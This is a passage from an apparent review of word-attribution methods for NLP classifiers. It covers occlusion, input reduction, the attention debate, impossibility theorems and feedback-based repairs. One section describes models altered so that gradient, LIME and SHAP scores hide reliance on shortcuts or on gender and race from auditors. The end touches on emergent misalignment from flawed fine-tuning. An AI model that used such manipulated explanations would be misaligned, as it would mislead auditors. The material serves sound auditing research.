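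The filters had a much larger effect than the scores. Deleting the highest-scoring word from film reviews changed DistilBERT's prediction in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% remained after filtering. More than nine in ten of the apparent failures were therefore invalid by the study's own standard.

Occlusion identifies the word whose removal changes the model's output most, so deleting that word will almost certainly change many predictions. But the most important word in a film review is often the one that expresses the opinion. Deleting "superb" from "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" removes the only praise, so changing the prediction to negative is correct. Other deletions leave an ungrammatical sentence, and an error on such a sentence is weak evidence of how the model handles normal text.

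The remaining 1.71% isn't an exact count of real failures either. Chen and Besenk had people judge 383 edited texts, and they considered only 19.3% of the direct deletions both natural and unchanged in category, although 37.5% had passed the filters. People judged 74.1% of the rewritten ablations valid, and the filters accepted 80.6%. Chen and Besenk also report that people agreed with 94.7% of the edits that the inference filter accepted. The published counts give this figure only if the labels for false positives and false negatives are swapped. As labelled, they give 73%.

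One of the paper's examples shows how lenient the filters are. It changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and both scores are within the limits. Many people would call the second sentence negative, in which case a changed verdict would be correct.

Rewriting is also slow, taking 4.71 seconds per test compared with 0.22 for simple edits. At these rates, simple edits produce about nine times as many verified failures per minute, though a person would have to discard many more of them.

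The verified failures did point to some specific shortcuts. Deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the model's category, even though the agency has nothing to do with the subject. Similarly, BART-large often misclassified a GitHub report when the word "bug" was removed, although the rest of the text clearly described an error. Relying on "bug" is less clearly a fault, because the word is a good reason to label something a bug report, but it becomes a fault when developers describe an error without using the word.

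## Reasons to doubt the scores, from 2018

Mudrakarta and colleagues took low scores as a sign that a system was ignoring words it should have used. That inference is only as reliable as the scores, and from 2018 other researchers looked for ways in which scores can mislead. They traced some problems to the models and some to the scoring methods. Others arise when people ask questions that can't be answered with a single number per word.

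### Deleting the unimportant words

If low-scoring words don't matter, deleting them should leave the words that do. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using a procedure they called input reduction. Their program scores each word with gradient times input, a fast approximation of occlusion. It deletes the lowest-scoring word, rescores the rest, and repeats this as long as the model's answer stays the same. It also follows several alternative deletions at each step to find the shortest possible input that keeps the answer.

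"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. It tested three models, which answered questions about passages, answered questions about images, and judged whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. It removed words only from the questions and hypotheses. On average, the questions shrank to 2.3 words and the hypotheses to 1.5. One model read a passage about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

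When crowd workers saw only such remnants, their score on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When Feng and colleagues showed them a remnant next to an equally short random selection of words from the same text, the workers had no clear preference.

Feng and colleagues mainly blame the models. Training raises the probability a model gives to the right answer, but doesn't lower its confidence when the input is only a fragment. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the passage named the practice grounds of two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score, so the program deleted it first. Without that word, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9 until only "did practice Super?" was left. The low score was informative in this case,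 because the model really did make little use of the team's name.

Feng and colleagues also complain that the scores change abruptly. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the program deleted just one supposedly unimportant word. They conclude that a heat map can mislead when a model combines words in complicated ways. But scores can also change abruptly when a method is working as intended. In the review model that needs either "brilliant" or "superb", occlusion gives both words a score of 0. After the program deletes "brilliant", the score of "superb" rises to 1, which is correct for the shorter review.

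Input reduction is better evidence about the model's confidence than about the original scores. It recomputes the scores on the shortened text after each deletion, and the search favours fragments that happen to preserve the answer, so the remnant isn't a list of the words that mattered in the original text.

Feng and colleagues tested a remedy, and the results support this reading. They trained the models further to make their predictions on the remnants as uncertain as possible. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the remnants of passage questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", and people's score on passage remnants rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened questions didn't help. The scoring method hadn't changed, so at least part of the nonsense had come from the models.

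### The attention dispute

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) examines networks in which an LSTM produces a vector hₜ for each word t. The network gives each vector a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and bases its answer on the weighted sum Σ αₜhₜ. These attention weights look like ready-made importance scores, so a reader who sees most of the weight on "waste" in a film review will naturally assume that this word led to the negative verdict.

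Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with gradients and with occlusion. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On long film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for occlusion. On newsgroup posts, both averages were below 0.15. The gradient and occlusion scores agreed considerably better with each other than with the weights, except on inference data.

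The LSTM probably lowers the agreement between attention and gradients. Its vector for "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a high weight on that vector isn't necessarily a high weight on the word itself. In a simpler network, where each vector depended on only one word, the agreement on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

Next, they kept the vectors and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. A search program then looked for the most different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and it frequently found some that were almost completely different from the originals. For one negative review, the new weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction stayed the same. The main exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital records. When it predicted diabetes, changing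 the weights did change its output, presumably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with other scores but not their second experiment. A network calculates its attention weights from the text, using parts trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Alternatives are also easy to find when the 179 words of an average review all feed into one number, and the existence of another explanation doesn't make the original one false.

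Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested giving every word the same weight. On two news datasets, this lowered F1 by less than one point. The models barely needed attention on these datasets, so the results there can't show whether attention explains anything. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original models' predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the new weights differed less from the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found.

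Finally, they tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals by passing the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table shows this network's F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
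| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and practically tied for best on the fourth. They pick out words that help with the task, so they are not arbitrary. But a word can help with a task without being the reason for a particular answer, and someone looking for a fault needs to know the reason. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that the alternative models should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction.

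*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants faithful word scores would use attention when other methods exist to provide them. Switching helps only if those methods are more faithful than attention. Jain and Wallace had not assumed this, and they explicitly used gradients and occlusion as comparisons, not as the truth. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still did not expect the debate to end soon.

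### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They instead checked whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

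Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. For two methods a and b and the k features that each ranks highest,

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

rank agreement = (number of features in the same position in both lists) / k

They then trained an LSTM to sort news texts by topic and scored its words with six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. For the top 11 words (k = 11), a quarter of the average text's length, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Gradients and gradient times input, whose formulas are closely related, had a feature agreement of 0.61, one of the higher results.

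The low rank agreement, which Krishna and colleagues describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, makes the methods look more different than they are. A feature counts as a disagreement even if it has moved by only one place. If one method ranks five words A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, C, D, E, A, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 0. Correlations over whole texts were higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for SHAP, but these are still too low to treat the methods as interchangeable.

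In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for a model that predicts risk scores for criminal defendants. They were asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as occlusion and integrated gradients do about the two words of praise. Methods can also agree and still be unfaithful, since similar formulas can share a weakness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that the methods agree more, with an adjustable setting for how much they disagree. This spares users a confusing choice, but the scores the methods agree on may still be wrong. A word the methods disagree about is a good candidate for a counterfactual test.

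### Models with misleading scores

A developer who wants to hide a shortcut could try to make the scores wrong on purpose. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) altered several BERT models so that gradient-based scores pointed to irrelevant words. The altered models gave the same answers as the originals on 99% of inputs for sentiment and 98% for inference. But in one version, the plain gradient ranked the first word of the text highest more than 98% of the time. In another case, the alteration hid that a model relied on gender to tell surgeons from physicians.

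This is possible because a gradient describes the response to a tiny change in a word's vector, and a model's output can be very sensitive to such changes while its answers to real text stay the same. Integrated gradients were the hardest to mislead, because they give identical scores to two models with identical outputs on every input. Even so, a further change to the sentiment model made them rank the wrong word first in nearly half of the cases.

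Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in the same year that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable too, and that a model could use attributes such as race or gender without either method revealing it. Both methods run the model on artificial variations of an input, and a model can behave differently on those than on real data.

Developers who examine their own models have no reason to manipulate the scores in this way. An outside auditor can't rule it out, and should be wary of scores that show no problem. Counterfactual tests with realistic texts are harder to evade, because if a model still uses the hidden attribute, its answers will change when that attribute is changed.

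### Distortion from masked words

Artificial inputs cause problems even when nobody is trying to deceive. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all remove or mask words, so the output can change because the altered text is strange rather than because the missing word mattered. Zhou and colleagues attributed the slightly positive SHAP scores of words like "for" to a bias against bad grammar, which may be a mild example of this problem.

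Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the term missingness bias for a systematic shift of this kind. To measure it, they compare how often the model chooses each class with and without masking:

bias = Σₖ Pₖ ln(Pₖ / Qₖ)

Pₖ is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class k, and Qₖ is the same share for complete inputs. If a model classifies half of all complete reviews as negative and 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. The bias is 0 if masking doesn't change the shares.

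This measure can miss errors and can also count legitimate changes as bias. If masking flips as many reviews from positive to negative as from negative to positive, the shares of positive and negative predictions stay the same and the bias is 0, however many predictions were wrong. An inference model should find fewer contradictions when the word "nobody" is hidden, but the measure counts that change as bias.

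Earlier remedies replaced the missing words with more natural ones, retrained the model on masked inputs or changed its design. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its output. They replace the model's class scores before softmax, z, with Wz + b. They fit W and b in a short training run so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the model's original output for the complete input. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of masked words, because the bias changes with the amount of masking.

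For text, they tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Even after retraining on masked questions, its bias was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other, not much less than in the example above. Across text, images and tables, the correction repeatedly reduced the bias more than retraining did. This required several corrections for different amounts of masking, because a single correction for all amounts usually did worse than retraining.

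Reducing bias doesn't necessarily improve word scores. Sridhar and colleagues measured the quality of LIME and SHAP explanations only for brain scans, where the correction improved it. Their text example is an exam question answered by GPT-4o-mini. With the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria", a typical sign of poisoning by the drug in question, and less to "suprapubic", which only indicates where the pain is. They say that medical experts and further tests would have to confirm the improvement. The new scores are more plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they are more faithful.

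Training rewards the correction for giving the same answer whether or not words are missing. If it did this for every masked text, deleting words would never change the answer, and all words would look unimportant. The correction can't go that far because it receives only the class scores, not the words, but some of the stability it adds may come from hiding real effects of deleting words.

### What the theorems rule out

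*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some questions, no method with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, can be reliable. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline (or the average output, if the baseline is a collection of inputs, as in SHAP). Linearity concerns models that add up a separate function of each input feature, F(x) = F₁(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ). For these models, a linear method gives xᵢ the score it would get from Fᵢ alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

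Two models with a single input illustrate the problem:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so integrated gradients give x a score of 1 in both. For g, the gradient along the path is 3 − 4α, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 3 − 2 = 1. But at x = 1, the gradient of f is 1 and the gradient of g is −1. Raising x to 1.1 increases the output of f to 1.1 and lowers that of g to 0.88. A positive score therefore doesn't show whether raising x would raise or lower the output.

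Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input under the following conditions:

- The scoring method is complete and linear.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any way the user might want to test inside that range and are made of a few straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

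The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bends the function further away until the difference from the baseline has any value one likes. Every score is therefore compatible with every local behaviour. Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Let the sensitivity be the probability of recognising a rising model and the specificity the probability of recognising a falling one, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

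specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores of a particular trained model may still be useful. For the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time for a simple family of curves. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and found that integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel. They ran no experiments on text.

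The theorems cover two practical questions. One is whether a person should raise or lower a value, such as their income, to get a better decision from a model. The other is whether changing a feature that should be irrelevant leaves the output unaffected, which is what people want to know about a suspected shortcut. Both questions concern changes near the current input, but the scores also depend on how the model behaves between that input and a distant baseline. For small enough changes, the plain gradient is enough to answer the second question perfectly, while complete and linear methods provably can't guarantee better results than guessing.

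What follows for words is less clear. The proofs assume continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say that they extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. With one such word, a complete score is the effect of deleting it. With several, the scores can still mislead, as in the example where integrated gradients give two words 0 although deleting either would change the verdict. The theorems don't apply to occlusion, gradients or LIME, which aren't complete. They also leave open whether real training produces models for which the scores are more informative. Later researchers studied this with models for which they knew the right answer.

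Other limits come from features that occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scoring each feature separately fails even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it ranks every feature above or below every other. If "brilliant" and "superb" always appear together, one training run may produce a model that relies on "brilliant" and another may produce one that relies on "superb". A complete ranking must then either change between runs or be wrong about at least one of the models.

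Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it directly by changing the feature and running the model again. If the output can't change too abruptly, they can calculate how many runs this takes. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing some pixels by up to 5% can alter the output by more than 1%. With ten pixels, about 20,000 random trials will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives. By the same formula, five trials are enough for a single pixel.

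The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can test every combination of words in a long document. The theorems don't rule out using the scores to decide which words to test first.

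## Repairing neural classifiers with feedback on words, from 2019

When a test confirms that a bag-of-words classifier relies on the wrong word, deleting the word from the vocabulary is enough to repair it. A neural network is harder to repair because it has no single weight for a word, and deleting the word would also remove its legitimate uses. For instance, a hate-speech detector shouldn't flag every post that contains "black", but it needs the word to detect some hateful posts. From 2019, researchers looked for ways to specify how much a word should influence a network's predictions.

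### Three ways to act on feedback

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort repairs by what they change, which can be the model's parameters, its training data or the training process.

Changing the parameters directly, as Kulesza's sliders did, takes effect immediately because it needs no retraining. But it is practical only when people can understand the parameters, and all four studies in the survey that did this used naive Bayes. Even with naive Bayes, the size of a correction can be arbitrary. One of the four studies raised a word's weight by 20% for the class a user linked it to and lowered it by 20% for the other class. This worked well, but it isn't clear why, or whether 20% is the best choice.

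Eleven of the 15 studies changed the training data, for example by correcting labels, deleting words or adding altered examples. This works with any model. Four studies changed the training process, and some combined two of the approaches. As of 2021, nobody had tested which approach suits which task or model.

### A penalty on importance

Ordinary training minimises the task loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, add a penalty:

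total loss = task loss + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the importance score of word i, tᵢ is its target score, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If a person has marked a word as irrelevant, its target is 0. Unmarked words add nothing to the sum.

Suppose training can produce two versions of a model. Version A has a task loss of 0.20 and gives a marked word a score of 0.6. Version B has a task loss of 0.25 and gives the word a score of 0.1. Ordinary training favors A because its task loss is lower. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.20 + 0.6² = 0.56 for A and 0.25 + 0.1² = 0.26 for B, so training favors B. If λ were below 1/7, A would still have the lower total loss.

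Because the penalty squares each score, it acts mostly on high scores. Lowering a score from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the penalty by 0.11, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0 does so by only 0.01.

Training also requires calculating how each of the network's weights affects the scores. Liu and Avci use integrated gradients, which allow this but slow training down. With 50 steps per score, training took 30 minutes instead of one, and with 10 steps it took six.

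### Identity terms in toxicity and hate-speech detectors

Liu and Avci, who worked at Google, tried the penalty on a small network that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. Without the penalty, the network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%, because people often use "gay" as an insult in such comments. The researchers listed identity terms and set the target score of each to 0. After training with the penalty, the probabilities were 14.1% and 14.4%.

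They compared this with two simpler remedies, giving more weight to training comments that contain identity terms and replacing all these terms with one placeholder. To measure bias, they inserted different identity terms into template sentences such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …", and calculated

false positive gap = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the model labels toxic, and FPRₜ is the same share among harmless sentences containing the term t. The false negative gap instead uses the share of toxic sentences that the model labels harmless.

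| | F1 on real comments | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| More weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One placeholder for all identity terms | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The penalty nearly closed both gaps without lowering F1. But the template sentences differ only in the identity term, so any model that ignores these terms will treat them alike. The effect on real comments was much smaller. Among those with an identity term, the share that the model wrongly classified as toxic fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, and the share of toxic comments it missed hardly changed.

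The penalty can also raise a word's importance. When training data was scarce, Liu and Avci improved the classifier by giving known toxic words a target of 1.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied a similar penalty to BERT. They took 25 identity terms from the strongest features of a bag-of-words classifier and trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. To count false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these terms and assumed none was hate speech.

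They scored words with a variant of occlusion that repeatedly replaces a word's neighbours with others suggested by a language model, measures the effect of masking the word each time, and averages the results. The score reflects what "black" contributes regardless of its immediate neighbours. Penalising this score therefore still lets the model use the word in combination with others, whereas penalising the ordinary occlusion score discourages this.

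| | F1 on Gab posts | Times articles not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| Identity terms deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| Penalty on ordinary occlusion, weight 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4% |
| Penalty on averaged occlusion, weight 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| Penalty on averaged occlusion, weight 1 | 66.7 | 90.1% |

Kennedy and colleagues report that their method reduces false alarms while maintaining or improving detection. No single setting was best at both, and the F1 of 69.5 is within the normal variation between training runs of plain BERT. The clearest result is that the stronger penalty and deletion both reduced false alarms from 22% of articles to about 10%, but F1 was three points higher with the penalty. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, BERT had far fewer false alarms to begin with, and the penalty made less difference.

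"Muslim" also fell 1,855 places in the ranking of the most important words, and "poisoned" rose 357 places into the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to use the context. But "ought", "alive" and "stayed" also entered the top 20, with "stayed" rising 5,606 places. These words have no obvious connection to hate speech, so the model may have replaced the old shortcut with new ones.

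In both studies, the researchers chose the words themselves, without feedback from anyone else. This is reasonable for a known fault, but it can't repair an unexpected one.

### FIND

People can find unexpected faults by looking at what a network has learned. In *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), they judge the network's parts instead of its predictions. The networks have 30 detectors that slide along the text, like those described in the first section, each covering two, three or four words. The repair has four steps:

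1. For each detector, the program collects the phrases in the training texts that it responds to, using layer-wise relevance propagation. It displays them as a word cloud, in which a larger font means a stronger response.
2. Ten Mechanical Turk workers look at each cloud and choose the class it fits, or say that it could be either.
3. The program compares the majority's answer with the class that the detector supports in the network. If they differ, it permanently sets the detector's outgoing weights to zero.
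4. It retrains the last layer on the original data, leaving the remaining detectors as they are.

For example, one cloud contained "love love" and "loves his". The workers' answers would disable this detector if a review classifier used it as evidence for a negative verdict, or if a program for sorting products used it at all.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues first tested whether people can judge detectors this way. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some detectors would be poor, and divided the detectors into three groups of ten by the workers' ratings. Disabling the best group lowered F1 from 0.73 to 0.68, and disabling the middle group lowered it to 0.71. Disabling the worst group raised it to 0.74, a gain well within the variation between networks. On product reviews, the groups ranked in the same order, but disabling even the worst one slightly reduced performance.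 The method failed on LSTMs, where disabling the middle group did more damage than disabling the best. The researchers suspect the word clouds didn't represent those networks accurately.

The second experiment was about gender bias. One set of networks classified biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and another detected abusive language. Workers were told not to treat gender terms as evidence for either class. Afterwards, one annotator went through the word clouds again and disabled every detector whose main phrases contained a gender term.

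| | False positive gap | False negative gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, workers' votes | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, single annotator | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive language, original | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive language, workers' votes | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive language, single annotator | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

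The workers' votes reduced the bias for biographies but increased it for abusive language. Many detectors responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The workers correctly said that such phrases were abusive, so those detectors stayed. The annotator removed those detectors, disabling 18 of the 30 on average, and F1 fell by four points.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested the networks on texts from other sources. The first two rows of the next table give the results of repeating a test from the LIME experiment, in which workers removed words from a classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism.

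| Trained on | Tested on | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Web pages about religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |

The networks had used names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" as signs of atheism, and workers disabled nearly half of the detectors. The clothing networks had subtler faults, such as treating "my 3 year old" as praise because parents often write it in positive reviews. Workers disabled only six detectors, and the gain was small.

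FIND doesn't scale easily to larger models. The main version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so someone would have to judge 768 sets of phrases. One feature can also respond to several patterns, some useful and some harmful, and disabling it removes them all.

### Right for one example, wrong overall

A correction can be right for one text and still make the model worse overall. Suppose 100 film reviews contain the word "long", of which 80 are negative and 20 positive. The model treats "long" as weak evidence against a film. It classifies all 80 negative reviews correctly but misclassifies ten of the positive ones. A reader sees one of these ten, about "a long, absorbing film", and marks "long" as irrelevant. The retrained model corrects all ten errors but misclassifies 25 negative reviews that it had previously got right only because of "long", so the total rises from ten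 errors to 25.

Tongshuang Wu and colleagues called this problem "local decision pitfalls" in 2019. FIND was meant to avoid it by asking workers about detectors rather than single predictions. Something similar still happened with the abusive-language networks, where the workers answered each question sensibly but their combined answers made the bias worse.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend combining feedback from several people, in addition to following the 2015 principles of showing the effect of every correction and letting people undo it. They also cite evidence that people comment mainly on the few words that differ most from what they expected, and that laypeople are bad at saying how much a weight should change. It is therefore safer to ask people which words are irrelevant than to ask for exact scores.

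The survey shows how little evidence there was in 2021. Thirteen of the 15 studies included classifying single texts, a task in which laypeople can easily give feedback on words. Ten used traditional classifiers such as naive Bayes, and only the two mentioned earlier used pretrained language models. Seven studies selected their participants, three hired crowd workers, four simulated the feedback, and one didn't report where the feedback came from. Simulation is cheaper and faster, but it leaves out the mistakes, interruptions and frustration of real people.

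### XMD and the 18% gain

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) lets people apply the penalty without programming. Its web page shows either one sentence with its scored words or a list of words ranked by their average importance. The user clicks on a word and chooses "remove", which sets its target score to 0, or "add", which sets it to 1. The program retrains the model with a penalty on the squared or absolute difference between the scores and their targets.

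A click in the list applies to every sentence that contains the word, so correcting "muslims" takes one click instead of hundreds. A mistaken click can therefore affect hundreds of sentences.

Lee and colleagues say that XMD improves performance on data from other sources by "up to 18%", but the published results contain no gain that large. The largest gain is for a model trained on single sentences from film reviews and tested on another set of film reviews.

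| Test data | No penalty | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (same source as training) | 93.4% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Amazon product reviews | 89.1% | 88.4% | 92.3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 89.0% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Other film reviews | 82.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

The rise from 82.0% to 94.5% is 12.5 percentage points, or about 15% of the original accuracy. It is still a large improvement, since it removes more than two thirds of the errors.

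The results for hate speech were mixed. Lee and colleagues set the target of identity terms to 0 in training posts the model had classified correctly, those it had misclassified, or all of them. They tried each option with two kinds of penalty, making six versions. None improved accuracy on all three outside datasets. On Gab posts, accuracy was 64.5% without the penalty and ranged from 59.3% to 67.9% with it.

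For film reviews, the researchers took the marked words from existing annotations, and for hate speech they used a list of identity terms, so none of this feedback came from people using the tool. Only two graduate students tried the interface, annotating 50 sentences with and without it. They needed about 60 seconds per sentence with the tool and 110 without, but the experiment doesn't show how good ordinary users' corrections would be.

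### Penalising a score that can mislead

A penalty trains a model to give a word a low score, but the model may still use the word. Wang and colleagues had already shown that a model can have misleading gradients and still give the same answers. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) examine this problem in an older penalty that uses the plain gradient.

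In the earlier review with two words of praise, the gradients for "brilliant" and "superb" are both 0. If someone marks both words as irrelevant, the penalty is therefore also 0, even though the classifier's prediction depends entirely on them.

Ghitu and colleagues therefore also check altered versions of the input and penalise the largest gradient they find:

penalty = λ × max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

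The mask m is 1 for marked features and 0 for the rest, so the bounded change ξ affects only the marked ones. In the example, removing "brilliant" raises the gradient for "superb" from 0 to 1, so the penalty takes effect. Finding the true maximum is too slow for large networks. For text, the program replaces marked words with others from the same list, at random or by searching for the replacement that gives the largest gradient.

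Most of the experiments use images, but one tests BERT on film reviews with a shortcut that the researchers planted in the training data. They put "spielberg" in front of every positive training review and "jonah" in front of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two names at random.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group of reviews |
|---|---|---|
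| No penalty | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient at the original text | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Largest gradient, random replacements | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Largest gradient, searched replacements | 86.8% | 83.0% |

Without a penalty, the model followed the names almost completely. The new penalty worked best, although its result for the worst group had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, compared with 20 for the older penalty. A program chose the marked words, so again no people took part.

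In the image experiments, marking too large an area did the most harm, because it also suppressed useful features. Marking too small an area did little harm, and marking only 20% of the training examples could be enough. If the same is true when real people mark text, they should mark a few words they are sure of and leave doubtful ones unmarked. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that a model with several shortcuts may rely more on the others when only some are suppressed.

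*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that word scores identified biased predictions in hate-speech detection effectively, and better than a language model acting as judge. This held even for models already trained with a penalty on the scores, which suggests that the penalty had not merely hidden the bias. The penalty also reduced bias while largely preserving performance. But the scores were not reliable for choosing the fairest of several models, so scores for single predictions are evidently less useful for judging how fair a model is overall. People in the 2016 LIME experiment had used scores to pick the better of two classifiers, but those differed in an obvious way.

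### Repairs from 2026

Changing parameters directly once required a model as simple as naive Bayes, but it is now possible in some neural networks. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start with an image that contains a misleading feature and a cleaned version of that image. For every layer of the network, they calculate integrated gradients with the misleading image as the baseline, so the scores divide up the change in output that the cleaning causes. The scores in each layer add up to the same total, which makes the layers comparable. The program then combines the scores with the direction of the planned edit to choose the layer where the edit should help most.

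It then edits that layer's weights so that the misleading image produces the same internal values as the clean one, while changing other associations as little as possible. A single cleaned image can be enough. The experiments use image classifiers, and the feedback is a cleaned input instead of an opinion about words. For text, someone would have to supply a version of the sentence without the shortcut, which is easy when the shortcut is an agency's name in a headline but hard when it is "no" in a contradiction.

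Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, apply scores to the training text of language models. They study emergent misalignment, in which a model that developers have trained further on narrow, flawed data starts to behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Their data consists of about 7,000 medical questions with confidently worded but wrong answers. They score each token (a word or part of a word) in the answers by how much the additional training raised its probability:

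scoreᵢ = log p_after(tokenᵢ) − log p_before(tokenᵢ)

These scores describe what a model learned from a training text, while the others in this section describe why a model gave a particular answer. In a Llama model, the top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the sum of all positive scores. Medical terms were rare among the highest-scoring tokens, while words that express certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were common.

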